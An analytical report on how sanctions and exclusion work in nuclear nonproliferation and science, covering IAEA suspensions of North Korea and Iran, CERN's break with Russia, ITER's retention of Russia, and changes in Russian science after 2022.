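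Coe also objected to what he took to be the book's low opinion of inducements. He argued that a reward for restraint is the counterpart of a penalty for violation and should work under the same conditions. France and Pakistan ignored American inducements because they expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Miller denied making a sweeping claim against inducements. He thought they had mattered in Iran and might have worked in Pakistan if the United States had offered something bigger, such as a stronger formal alliance. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) goes further than either of them. Using data from 1945 to 2012, it found that coercion often raised the risk of further proliferation and that cooperative offers did better. Part of this difference may arise because governments tend to coerce the most determined states.

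Macdonald's doubts about what the target governments were thinking are the hardest to answer. Miller had many American documents but few from inside the governments he believes the threat deterred, and he inferred what they feared from what they did. But a government may believe a threat and still defy it, or give up a programme for other reasons. Taiwan, for example, might have found the American threats credible and carried on because it thought it could hide its work. Miller agreed that more evidence from the target countries would have improved the book.

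### Whether compliance still pays

By 2019 Miller himself was worried about whether states could trust that complying would spare them punishment. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American security think tank CNAS, he argued that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes.

Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but crippling sanctions stayed in place, and in 2003 the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later Washington backed the NATO air campaign that helped topple Muammar Qaddafi. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 and was complying when the Trump administration withdrew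 from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Miller also lists North Korea, where neither side kept its commitments. The United States delayed promised benefits under a deal that had frozen plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme.

None of these governments was a close American partner, and countries such as South Korea may have learned little from their treatment because they have decades of other dealings with the United States to go on. But Bell and colleagues (2023) give a reason to worry about partners too, since they attribute the long-term credibility of American nuclear deals partly to consensus between the political parties and argue that the foundations of the policy are eroding. Miller proposed involving Congress earlier in such deals and providing sanctions relief promptly, so that the next president would have less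 reason or opportunity to undo them.

### Programmes outside the system are harder to see

In his 2017 article, Miller argues that taking part in the civil nuclear trade restrains a country by giving it something to lose and by making secret weapons work easier to detect. Foreign suppliers visit, intelligence agencies have visible buildings and known scientists to watch, and safeguards normally come with the equipment. He counts 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue a bomb. Argentina is the only country where a power reactor was running before a weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a weapon at all.

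States that worked outside the civil nuclear trade more often surprised those monitoring them. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s, and American intelligence learned of the weapons programme only a few years later. North Korea began building its reactor about 1980. The United States noticed it in 1982, recognised in 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea aimed to build a bomb.

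Iraq comes closest to being a state driven underground. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment, which went largely undetected. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to make progress. When the Gulf War ended the effort, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. An air raid caused the shift to secret enrichment, and losing access to a shared resource might not have had the same effect. Still, a government that loses its civil nuclear partners becomes much harder to monitor.

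### India after 1974

India's case shows the effect of losing suppliers more directly. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and for which the United States had provided heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976.

The break left India with an unfinished Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan, which Indian engineers completed by 1981. They then built a series of reactors based on the Canadian design, beginning with two near Madras, and heavy water plants to supply them. The plants had trouble at first, and for a time India evaded restrictions on foreign supplies while developing its own. In 1983, a West German dealer diverted a shipment of Norwegian heavy water to India.

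American fuel was easier to replace. India's two American-built reactors at Tarapur needed enriched uranium, and India refused the full safeguards that the 1978 law required. Carter kept the shipments going for a while with presidential waivers, as Sarkar notes in the roundtable. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and China and Russia later sold some too.

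The most lasting effect was on inspection. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could enter only plants where a foreign supplier had insisted on safeguards. Safeguards covered Tarapur and the Canadian-designed reactors in Rajasthan, but not the reactors near Madras, the reprocessing plant at Trombay, or Dhruva, a large research reactor that India built itself, started in 1985, and used to make plutonium for weapons. If Canada had stayed, it could have demanded safeguards on each new reactor it sold, but once India was building its own, there was no supplier to demand them.

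The embargo nevertheless had some success in denying India nuclear technology and fuel. India's home-built reactors were small for many years, and by 2008 a uranium shortage was holding its power stations to about half their capacity. But the embargo did not make India give up the bomb, and India tested again in 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule requiring full safeguards. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, finished and unfinished, to inspection. It kept the other eight closed to inspectors, along with Dhruva and its fast breeder programme. India thus regained access to the world market without disarming, which may have encouraged other governments to think they could wait out an embargo too.

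### The IAEA's power to suspend, and Iran

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute gives the Agency its own power to exclude states. If inspectors report that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the 35-state Board of Governors calls on the state to remedy the violation and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not take full corrective action within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail or suspend assistance from the Agency or its members and ask for the return of material and equipment. The Agency may also suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member under Article XIX, but only for persistent violations and with a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where all members sit.

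The Board used the milder power against North Korea on 10 June 1994, when it suspended all technical assistance except medical projects. North Korea left the Agency three days later. The suspension gave it no reason to stay, but it can hardly have left mainly over a few aid projects, because it had been at odds with the inspectors for more than a year.

The Board found Iran in breach of safeguards in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. That December the Council limited the Agency's technical cooperation with Iran mainly to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. In March 2007 the Board stopped or cut back 22 of 55 projects. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at its main enrichment plant at the time and about 19,000 by late 2013. The projects were worth very little to Iran compared with its enrichment programme, which it could run without the Agency.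 The much broader sanctions on its oil and banks probably did more to bring about the 2015 agreement, which limited enrichment, widened inspection and lifted the restrictions on technical cooperation.

After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the agreed limits, and in 2021 it ended the additional inspections it had accepted. On 12 June 2025 the Board again declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

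In September 2025 Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the old UN sanctions, including the limits on technical cooperation, although Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. In November the Board demanded a full account of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Before the June attacks, the Agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its inspectors still could not verify where that material was when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Diplomacy over the war was continuing when world leaders met at the United Nations that September, according to a news summary from CNAS.

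## What did CERN's break with Russia achieve, and why did ITER keep Russia in?

CERN's break with Russia expressed its member states' condemnation of the war in Ukraine and ended hundreds of physicists' access to the world's largest particle collider, but there is no sign that it changed Russian policy. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, kept Russia because its founding agreement provides no way to expel a member and the reactor needs Russian parts. Both facilities offer much more than the aid projects that the IAEA withdrew from North Korea and Iran, since no country has its own equivalent of either facility.

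### How CERN ended the cooperation

Soviet physicists first worked with CERN in the 1950s, and by 2022 about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia took part in its research, Physics Today reports. Russia was an observer, had never been a member state, and had no vote on CERN's governing Council. It supplied people and equipment under a five-year agreement signed in 2019.

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. Later that month it condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion and stopped giving contracts to new people from institutes in Russia. Exchanges of money, materials and staff also stopped. The Council's June resolution, *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), declared an intention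 to end the 2019 agreement when it expired. The Council confirmed this in December 2023, and the cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

The Council does not publish its votes. Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, an English version of an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023. That would leave at most 17 of the 23 member states in favour. The June 2022 resolution needed two thirds of all members, or 16. If the same rule applied in December 2023, the decision had at most one vote to spare.

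In its resolution, the Council gave a reason for the break but made no demand and set no condition for Russia's return. It stated that aggression by one country against another contradicts CERN's values, and recalled that governments had founded the laboratory after the Second World War to bring nations together in peaceful science. It promised to take further decisions as events in Ukraine developed, but did not say whether a ceasefire would be enough or Russia would have to withdraw fully. It also did not promise to readmit an institute that retracted its statement in support of the war. The EU's decision on Hungary, by contrast, had specified which laws the government needed to change.

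The Council announced its intention to break with Russia more than two years ahead, so for a time the break also served as a threat with a deadline. In T-invariant's *Kovalchuk proposes that our scientists become a dish on the table*, Andrei Seryakov, a physicist from St Petersburg who spent ten years working with CERN, says the delay relieved him because he and many others thought everything would be over within two years. The war went on. The Russian government had already accepted heavy casualties and broad economic sanctions, and it was not going to withdraw its army to keep its access to CERN. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a similar threat could prevent a smaller violation.

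### What the break cost

The end of the agreement affected more than 400 researchers, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Seryakov's figure is 800, perhaps because he includes people who had already stopped coming. CERN tried to help those it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments, and those who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against the government. About 90 found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

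Those who left also lost their share in future discoveries. Experimental data belong to the collaboration that gathers them, and outsiders see only what it releases. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research, told Physics Today that departing Russians would stay on author lists for a year, like anyone else who leaves. Seryakov objects that they did not choose to leave, and that others will publish for decades from data Russian physicists helped collect.

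CERN lost Russian payments of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments and had to replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades. It found other suppliers for the magnets Russia was meant to provide. Mnich thought his colleagues had in most cases managed to pass on what the departing physicists knew, but he allowed that science might suffer in places. Seryakov suspected that the physicists' departure was delaying the collider's next upgrade. Any delay was limited, since CERN shut the collider down in June 2026 for four years of rebuilding (Mironov, 2026, *ЦЕРН сообщил о завершении научных работ на Большом адронном коллайдере*).

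The long notice probably limited these losses, because it gave CERN time to reassign work. It also protected established Russian scientists, but students who had not yet joined an experiment lost their chance immediately, because CERN took no new people from Russian institutes after March 2022.

### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), at Dubna near Moscow, is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries and has its own agreement with CERN. In a second resolution of June 2022, the CERN Council (2022) noted that Russia pays most of JINR's costs and promised to review the agreement before its renewal date in January 2025. When the Council voted in June 2024, 13 of the 23 member states wanted to end the agreement, three short of the required two thirds, according to Meduza. Swissinfo found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, while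 many others abstained. Because CERN's agreements renew automatically, the abstentions were enough to extend this one, by its terms until January 2030.

The exception is narrow because the restrictions of March 2022 stayed in force. Existing work may continue, but CERN and JINR start no new projects together, and only JINR scientists who were already taking part may continue. Seryakov puts their number at about 400. Nobody may replace those who retire or leave, so the group can only shrink.

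Critics regard JINR as a Russian institute with an international name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's main experiments, told Physics Today that Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its staff. She also counted at least 78 Russian institutes that work with JINR and are under sanctions for obtaining, or trying to obtain, goods for the Russian military. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, says some of the research in Dubna has military as well as civilian applications. A week before the vote, President Putin visited the institute and said joint work by science and industry was crucial to Russia's security.

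CERN replied that it does only peaceful research and that its remaining ties to JINR are symbolic. Hannes Jung, a retired physicist at the German laboratory DESY, values those ties as a channel of communication, and Hungary's delegate defended them as a research collaboration that works well. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist who grew up in Dubna, sees little risk of leaks because Russian scientists on military projects do not publish in open journals. This argument is weak, since a physicist could learn something at CERN and pass it on to a colleague who never publishes. Hryn'ova's figures are also inconclusive, because they show how close JINR is to military suppliers but not that anything from CERN reached those suppliers.

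### What the excluded physicists did next

Some physicists turned to machines in Russia. *Banished from CERN, Russian physicists regroup and look to China for collaboration!*, Picciano's reproduction of a report from the journal *Science*, describes their plans. JINR is building a collider called NICA, and the Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics, in Siberia, is working on two small ones. The smaller is 24 metres around, while CERN's ring is more than 26 kilometres. Fedor Ratnikov, a physicist in Moscow, calls the Russian projects worthy but less advanced. Seryakov estimates that about 15% of the physicists who analysed data from CERN's collider could retrain for NICA. The rest mostly study things that only that collider can produce, such as the Higgs boson, so Russia can replace only part of what the physicists lost.

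The Budker Institute also plans to join China's project for a collider that could surpass CERN's in energy. That collider has not been built, so it offers little to a physicist who needs data now. The 90 or so physicists who changed employers kept the most access, but they had to leave Russian institutes, as part of a wider emigration of scientists after 2022.

Nobody has shown that the break pushed physicists into military work. Glazov told Physics Today that young people shut out of CERN might put their skills to use for Russian military aims. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, similarly suggest that frustrated scientists "may now be motivated to engage in military research". Both are predictions, given without examples. The lack of known cases proves little because military research is secret. Even if cases came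 to light, the break might not be the cause, since the war has given Russian institutes many other reasons to work for the army.

There is better evidence that Russian officials made the isolation worse. Some physicists hoped that staff of excluded institutes could take a second affiliation with JINR and continue at CERN through it. Mikhail Kovalchuk, an associate of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre, forbade this for everyone under his control, at the institute and at the many universities and laboratories linked to it. Several scientists confirmed the ban to T-invariant, and Seryakov says anyone who disobeyed would lose their job. Kovalchuk also fiercely criticised a plan to let Russian scientists keep working at CERN through a new organisation outside Russia.

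The JINR route would have helped few people, because CERN was accepting nobody new from JINR and JINR had no money for hundreds of extra posts. In giving his reasons, Kovalchuk called the break a "gift" that would bring trained specialists home. Seryakov points out that most of them had never left, since they worked at Russian institutes and only travelled to Geneva, where at most a few dozen lived all year. The Council and Kovalchuk wanted opposite things from the break, but both closed off ways for Russian physicists to keep working openly.

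### The case against the break

Physicists at DESY and CERN founded the Science4Peace Forum in spring 2022 to oppose bans of this kind. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023) summarises the forum's petition, which argues that scientific sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt people who took risks to condemn the war. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion. Glazov adds that isolating such people might push them towards the other side.

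Gerson Sher, a retired American official, supports the break even though he spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states. He told Physics Today that he believes in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy, but that this is "a hot war", and he expects relations to resume when it ends. Other supporters stress that Russian institutes backed the invasion. That is a fair reason to shun the institutes, but the statements came from their heads, and many physicists disagreed with them. The petition is probably right that the Russian government felt no pressure, but this is a weak objection because the Council never promised that the break would end the war.

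Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, raise another objection, asking whether countries will still pay for shared projects that may later exclude them, or will invest in other regions instead. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of payment systems gives some reason to expect countries to hold back, but Ali and colleagues do not name any that has. They want CERN to let former collaborators keep their access to the data, and to treat all authors alike in its papers. After the invasion, CERN's experiments stopped naming the institutes of their Russian and Belarusian authors, while Belle II, an experiment in Japan, dropped the institutes of all its authors.

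CERN has restored ties after a similar break before. In the 1990s, under a United Nations embargo over the war in Bosnia, it ended all cooperation with Serbia and Montenegro and shut down their computer links. Natasa Raicevic, a Montenegrin physicist who contributed to Albrecht and colleagues' collection, considers this harsher than anything CERN did to Russia. Serbia later joined CERN as a member state. But the UN had imposed that embargo, and once the UN lifted it, CERN had no reason to stay away. In Russia's case, the member states will have to agree among themselves that the time has come. Götz Neuneck, a German arms control expert in the same collection, is less opposed to the sanctions than most of Science4Peace. He accepts that scientists should not be naive about military misuse, but wants governments to lift the measures quickly once conditions are right.

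### Why ITER could not expel Russia

ITER aims to show that nuclear fusion can produce energy on a large scale. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has an article on withdrawal but none on expulsion. The ITER Council, where all seven members sit, can recommend amendments only by unanimous vote, so Russia could block an amendment to expel it. The other members cannot simply wait for the agreement to expire, as CERN did with its own, because its initial term is 35 years, according to Garant's *Article 24 Duration and Termination*.

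In 2022 the White House decided to wind down research with Russian state institutions, but it had no authority to do so at ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked how the EU could end its dependence on Russia in the project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, replied that a member can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

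Even with an expulsion rule, the other members might have hesitated to expel Russia, because it supplies parts of the reactor. The EU bears 45.6% of the construction costs and each of the other members 9.1%, but they provide nine tenths of these contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. Russia makes superconductors, heating equipment, switchgear and the ring-shaped magnet for the top of the reactor. Sanctions on Russian ships delayed that magnet for months in 2022, and a scientist on the project told the news agency AFP that the reactor would not work without it (*Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*, 2022). Russia still has other equipment to deliver, including the last of four test facilities, which is due by the end of 2029 according to *Getting Ready for Tests at ITER*, a newsletter article from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear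 company. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), Teodorescu Måwe, one of the questioners in the European Parliament, calls Russia's membership deeply problematic but concedes that removing one party would endanger the whole project.

A German case suggests that needing a partner's parts can make it as hard to cut ties as a treaty does. Germany broke off scientific cooperation with Russia within days of the invasion, including on FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. According to Seryakov, the Germans were renegotiating contracts with JINR before the end of the year because they had designed the machine around magnets made in Dubna. CERN could cut ties more easily because it could buy its magnets elsewhere.

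ITER has since moved closer to Russian institutions. On 4 June 2026 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute. According to ITER (2026), it covers sharing scientific information, joint research, training young scientists and jointly supervising doctoral students. Kovalchuk signed for the institute, which also gave Barabaschi an honorary doctorate. On 16 July Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a 20-person delegation, including the director of JINR, to the ITER site in France (ITER, 2026). A Kurchatov delegation had come the day before to discuss joint studies of plasma disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over a reactor's superheated fuel, and joint training in running such reactors.

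Kovalchuk had refused to let his staff reach CERN through JINR, but he welcomes cooperation in which Russia is a full member. In December he said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, as Prime's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026) reports. These posts would not give Moscow formal control, since the ITER Council appoints senior staff and the founding agreement forbids them to take instructions from any government. ITER has also agreed to help train Russian students, whom CERN shut out first.

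Critics in Ukraine object to Russia's continued membership in ITER. In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) argues that politicians should at least debate it openly, since Russia invaded Ukraine and its army uses a captured nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, as a base. Grynyov's worry about dual-use research in Dubna also applies to ITER, because the ITER agreement entitles Russia to the same information as the other members. Russia can also veto any ITER Council proposal to add sensitive equipment or technology to international export control lists, because such proposals must be unanimous.

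### What outsiders can see, and what leverage remains

CERN's scientists used to know a good deal about Russian particle physics because they did much of it together with Russians. The measures of March 2022 reduced what they could learn. Fewer Russians come to Geneva, and CERN's scientists no longer sit on the scientific committees of JINR or of institutes in Russia, where they could learn what those institutes planned to do at home. The 400 or so people from JINR who remain can provide information mainly about experiments in Switzerland.

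Outsiders see more of Russia's work through ITER. Russian specialists work beside Europeans at the site, and some Russian equipment has to pass acceptance tests before it leaves the factory. The agreement also requires each member to host a field team run by ITER. AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024) reports that Barabaschi travels to Russia and visited the research town of Troitsk in October 2024. But all of this concerns civilian fusion, and Russia sees as much of its partners' work as they see of Russia's. Neither CERN nor ITER has inspectors like the IAEA's, who can look for work that a government would rather hide. If Russian physicists moved into weapons research, colleagues at a shared facility might notice that they had stopped coming, but not what they were doing instead.

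CERN has used up most of its leverage. It could offer to take Russia back, but the physicists who would gain most have little influence over the war, and Kovalchuk, who does have influence with Putin, says Russia is better off outside CERN. Ending the JINR agreement at its next renewal would hardly trouble him either, since he opposed using the agreement as a way into CERN.

ITER's other members could never threaten to expel Russia, and for now Russia could hurt them by delivering its parts late. They will need Russia less once the last parts arrive, while Russia will still want the results of ITER's planned 20 years of experiments. But the agreement already entitles Russia to those results, so its partners cannot make access to them conditional on Russia's behavior.

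## How did Russian science change after 2022?

After 2022, Russian science lost people and most of its formal ties with the West, worked more with China, and came under closer watch from Russia's security services, but it did not collapse. There is no evidence that cutting it off changed Russian policy, though that was probably not the aim of many of the measures.

### What Russian institutes lost, and who decided

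CERN's break with Russia affected several hundred physicists, but other losses affected researchers throughout the country. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) separates what governments withdrew from what companies withdrew. The main steps in its chronology follow.

| Date | Loss | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | New Horizon Europe contracts and payments on existing EU grants | European Commission |
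| March 2022 | Sales by about 15 academic publishers | The publishers |
| April 2022 | The part of Russian state bodies in running EU projects | European Union (sanctions) |
| April–May 2022 | The databases Scopus and Reaxys | Elsevier |
| May 2022 | The database Web of Science | Clarivate |
| June 2022 | US agencies' work with Russian state research institutions | White House |
| August 2022 | American dealings with two leading technical universities | US Treasury (sanctions) |
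| End of 2026 | English editions of Russian Academy of Sciences journals | Pleiades, a publishing group |

Scopus and Web of Science index published research, and Reaxys holds chemical data. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription research. By April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organisations were on at least one Western sanctions list, but the publishers had stopped selling to research organisations throughout Russia and Belarus. To the extent that the publishers were reacting to sanctions, they over-complied on a large scale. Russian researchers might therefore remain without access to databases such as Reaxys even if governments lifted every sanction.

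The publishers stopped selling to Russian institutes but kept publishing their papers. Plastun, Makarenko and Hryn'ova (2024), in *Science vs Propaganda*, found 625 papers from 2023 in Scopus that listed Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, as a Russian city. Springer Nature and its partner Pleiades had published 194 of them. Plastun and her colleagues object to the addresses, but the count also shows how open Western journals remained.

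Sanctions bar the sale of scientific equipment and software to listed organisations, but the effects are slower to appear. A first-person account in The Moscow Times' *How 2022 Wiped Out a Decade of Progress in Russian Science* (2023) warned that the lack of new deliveries would shut down whole fields within a few years. Three years later, Orlova sees damage in the natural sciences but no collapse, partly because China exports equipment to Russia and lets Russians use its facilities. She thinks the social sciences and humanities suffered far more, since they depended on travel and open exchange and got little help from the state. Russian universities have also started dozens of courses for a trade system that works around sanctions. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, whose rector the EU has sanctioned, offers four.

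### How many scientists left

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), the largest study of the scientists themselves, tracks scholars from 2000 to 2023 by the addresses on their papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research. It covers 1.5 million papers and nearly 890,000 scholars linked to Russia, and a smaller set for Ukraine.

Ding classifies only people who published from their home country before 2014 and published again in 2014 or later. Scholars "stayed" if all their later papers list home addresses and "departed" if all of them list foreign ones. Taken literally, this leaves out a physicist who worked in Moscow until 2022 and then emigrated, because she has Russian addresses after 2014. The supplement instead counts a scholar as departing in the year when all of that year's papers list foreign institutions. The yearly figures make sense only under the supplement's rule.

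By Ding's count, more than 5,500 scholars left Russia and published abroad in 2023. The number of scholars active in Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023.

To test whether departures broke with their earlier trend, Ding uses an interrupted time series. This is a regression that fits a line to the yearly figures and lets it jump and change slope at chosen dates, here 2014 and 2022:

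Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂L₂₀₁₄ + β₃P₂₀₁₄ + β₄L₂₀₂₂ + β₅P₂₀₂₂ + error.

Y is the number of departures, and T counts the years from 2000. Each L switches from 0 to 1 at its date, and each P counts the years since then, starting at 1. For Russia, departures did not jump significantly in 2014, but their yearly increase then rose by about 697. In 2022, departures jumped by 3,294 and the yearly increase rose by a further 2,929, and both changes are statistically significant.

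Departures clearly rose, but the estimates for 2022 do not reliably measure how much, because the data cover only two years after the break. A line whose jump and slope are both free to vary will fit any two points exactly, so it cannot show that a lasting trend began. The estimates also conflict with Ding's own count. They imply about 9,150 more departures in 2023 (3,294 + 2 × 2,929) than the old trend would have produced, but the total for that year was about 5,500.

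Papers often appear a year or so after the work behind them, so some people who seem to have left in 2022 had gone before the invasion. Ding's figures were already rising from about 2020. The study also leaves out anyone who returned before the end of 2023. People who left shortly before that cutoff had little time to return, and they are counted even if they have since gone home, so the latest years look worse than earlier ones.

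The fall in active scholars is even harder to interpret. A broader count in the supplement fell from 283,000 to 232,000. That count had tripled between 2013 and 2021, even though researchers' share of the Russian workforce shrank over the decade to 2020, according to HSE data quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Faces Talent Drain as War and Repression Drive Scientists Abroad*. The count must therefore reflect publishing habits as well as the number of researchers. OpenAlex also got worse at linking papers to countries. The share of papers worldwide with no country attached rose from 35% in 2022 to 42% in 2023, which could make some Russian scholars look inactive.

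Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, used Scopus to track changes in the country each researcher listed most often. Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, with physics, computer science and mathematics among the worst affected fields. Ding's figure of 5,500 would be about 2.4% of the scholars active in Russia in 2023, but it ignores arrivals and probably includes people who later returned. Lovakov found no significant rise in moves to China, which Ding lists among the main destinations. Both could be right, since Ding's list of destinations covers every departure since 2014.

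Orlova cites estimates of 6,000 to 10,000 emigrant scientists. She considers the loss small for the country but serious for certain laboratories at top universities, where about 30% of the staff have changed affiliation. It is unclear how many will come back. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences has declared that they are returning in large numbers, while HSE researchers found emigration at its highest since the Soviet Union broke up, as Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, reports. Among wartime emigrants of all professions, no more than 8% have returned since summer 2023, according to research cited in The Bell's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?*

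### New partners and different subjects

Scholars who stayed in Russia shifted their collaboration away from the West, gradually at first and then faster. In Ding's data, western and northern Europe's share of their international collaboration fell from 41% in 2013 to 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. The share of eastern and south-eastern Asia, mainly China, rose from 5% to 13% over the same decade. In engineering, China's share rose from 1.4% before 2014 to 12.9% after 2022. Social scientists spread their collaboration more widely, and only a small part of their work shifted to China.

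Physics seems to be an exception, because the American share of Russian physicists' collaboration stayed at 14.6% after 2022. But Ding excludes papers with more than 100 authors so that a few giant experiments do not dominate the figures. Collider physics, the field in which CERN ended its cooperation, produces many such papers, so the figures leave out much of its research.

*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) covers a later year and includes papers with any number of authors. In nine EU countries, the rate of joint papers with Russia fell substantially between 2010 and 2024. The fall was steepest in physics, where the rate for papers involving at least three countries fell from 24.3% to 14.8%. Hladchenko notes that a decline in such papers coincided with Russia's suspension from Horizon Europe in 2022.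 Rates also fell markedly in engineering but changed comparatively little in medicine and the life and environmental sciences. The study counts only cited papers, so its figures for 2024 may change. Even so, many European scientists evidently kept writing with Russian colleagues after their institutions had broken off relations.

Chinese partners replaced some of what Russian institutions lost, and much of this realignment is public. Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow founded in partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022. By 2026 it had more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres, according to Orlova. She also reports that China accounts for 22% of Russia's joint papers in Scopus, more than any other country. The two governments' science funds also pay for joint projects. The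 first joint project listed in the Russian Science Foundation's *Перечень поддержанных проектов в рамках конкурса 2025 года* is for materials that separate and detect heavy water.

The subjects of research also changed. Ding finds that scholars who stayed published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, and more on food security and Russia's economic development. Ding attributes the decline to sanctions and the growth to government priorities. But both trends began many years before 2022, so the latest sanctions can explain only part of them. Fewer papers on plasma physics could mean that a laboratory lacked spare parts, or that it had moved to work it is not allowed to publish.

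### Exclusion, war and the Russian state

Comparing Russia with Ukraine helps separate the effects of war from those of exclusion. Ukrainian scientists suffered far more from the fighting but were not excluded. In Ding's data, the number of Ukrainian scholars with both a home and a foreign affiliation rose from about 6,300 in 2021 to 8,200 in 2023, while the Russian number fell from 22,400 to 19,500. War alone therefore does not cut a country's scientists off from international research. The comparison is imperfect because Western governments gave Ukrainians special help, and it does not show how much of Russia's losses were due to foreign institutions and how much to the Russian state.

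Some of the state's controls on science are older than the exclusion. In 2015, a biology institute at Moscow State University told its staff to show every paper to the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, before sending it to a journal, according to *Expanded Russian secrecy law tightens researchers’ freedom to publish* (Guinnessy, 2015).

Controls have since grown much stricter. A law of June 2025 gave the FSB power to oversee Russian scientists' work with foreigners. Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific collaboration abroad* (2025) reports that its stated purpose was to monitor transfers of research abroad. According to Charter97 (2025), the rules that followed require an institute to report any project with foreign participants to the science ministry, which has five days to pass the report to the FSB. The FSB then has 60 days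 to allow or forbid the foreigners' participation. The rules took effect for state-funded research in spring 2026 and will cover other organisations from September 2028. They apply only to fields on an official list, which did not yet exist when *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2025) described them. The New Times (2025) reports that the defence ministry and other security bodies had their own projects exempted, leaving the FSB to check civilian science.

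Russia introduced two more rules in 2026. Since February, scientists have had to notify the state before sending abroad a publication with genetic information on three or more people. In November, the FSB extended its list of unclassified facts that it considers dangerous in foreign hands. Most are military, including cooperation between defence companies and weapons developers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB expands list of sensitive information* (2026). Anyone who collects such facts under foreign influence risks being labelled a "foreign agent", which brings financial restrictions. In some cases, prosecutors could charge them with treason, according to *Rozrost Lewiatana. Nowe uprawnienia Federalnej Służby Bezpieczeństwa FR* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a research centre in Warsaw.

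Prosecutions probably do more than paperwork to make scientists cautious. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them on treason charges. More than 9,000 signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, and FSB officers are still pressing signatories to withdraw their names. According to The Moscow Times' Russian service, T-invariant found in September 2026 that universities were not renewing the contracts of people on unofficial lists of the "unreliable".

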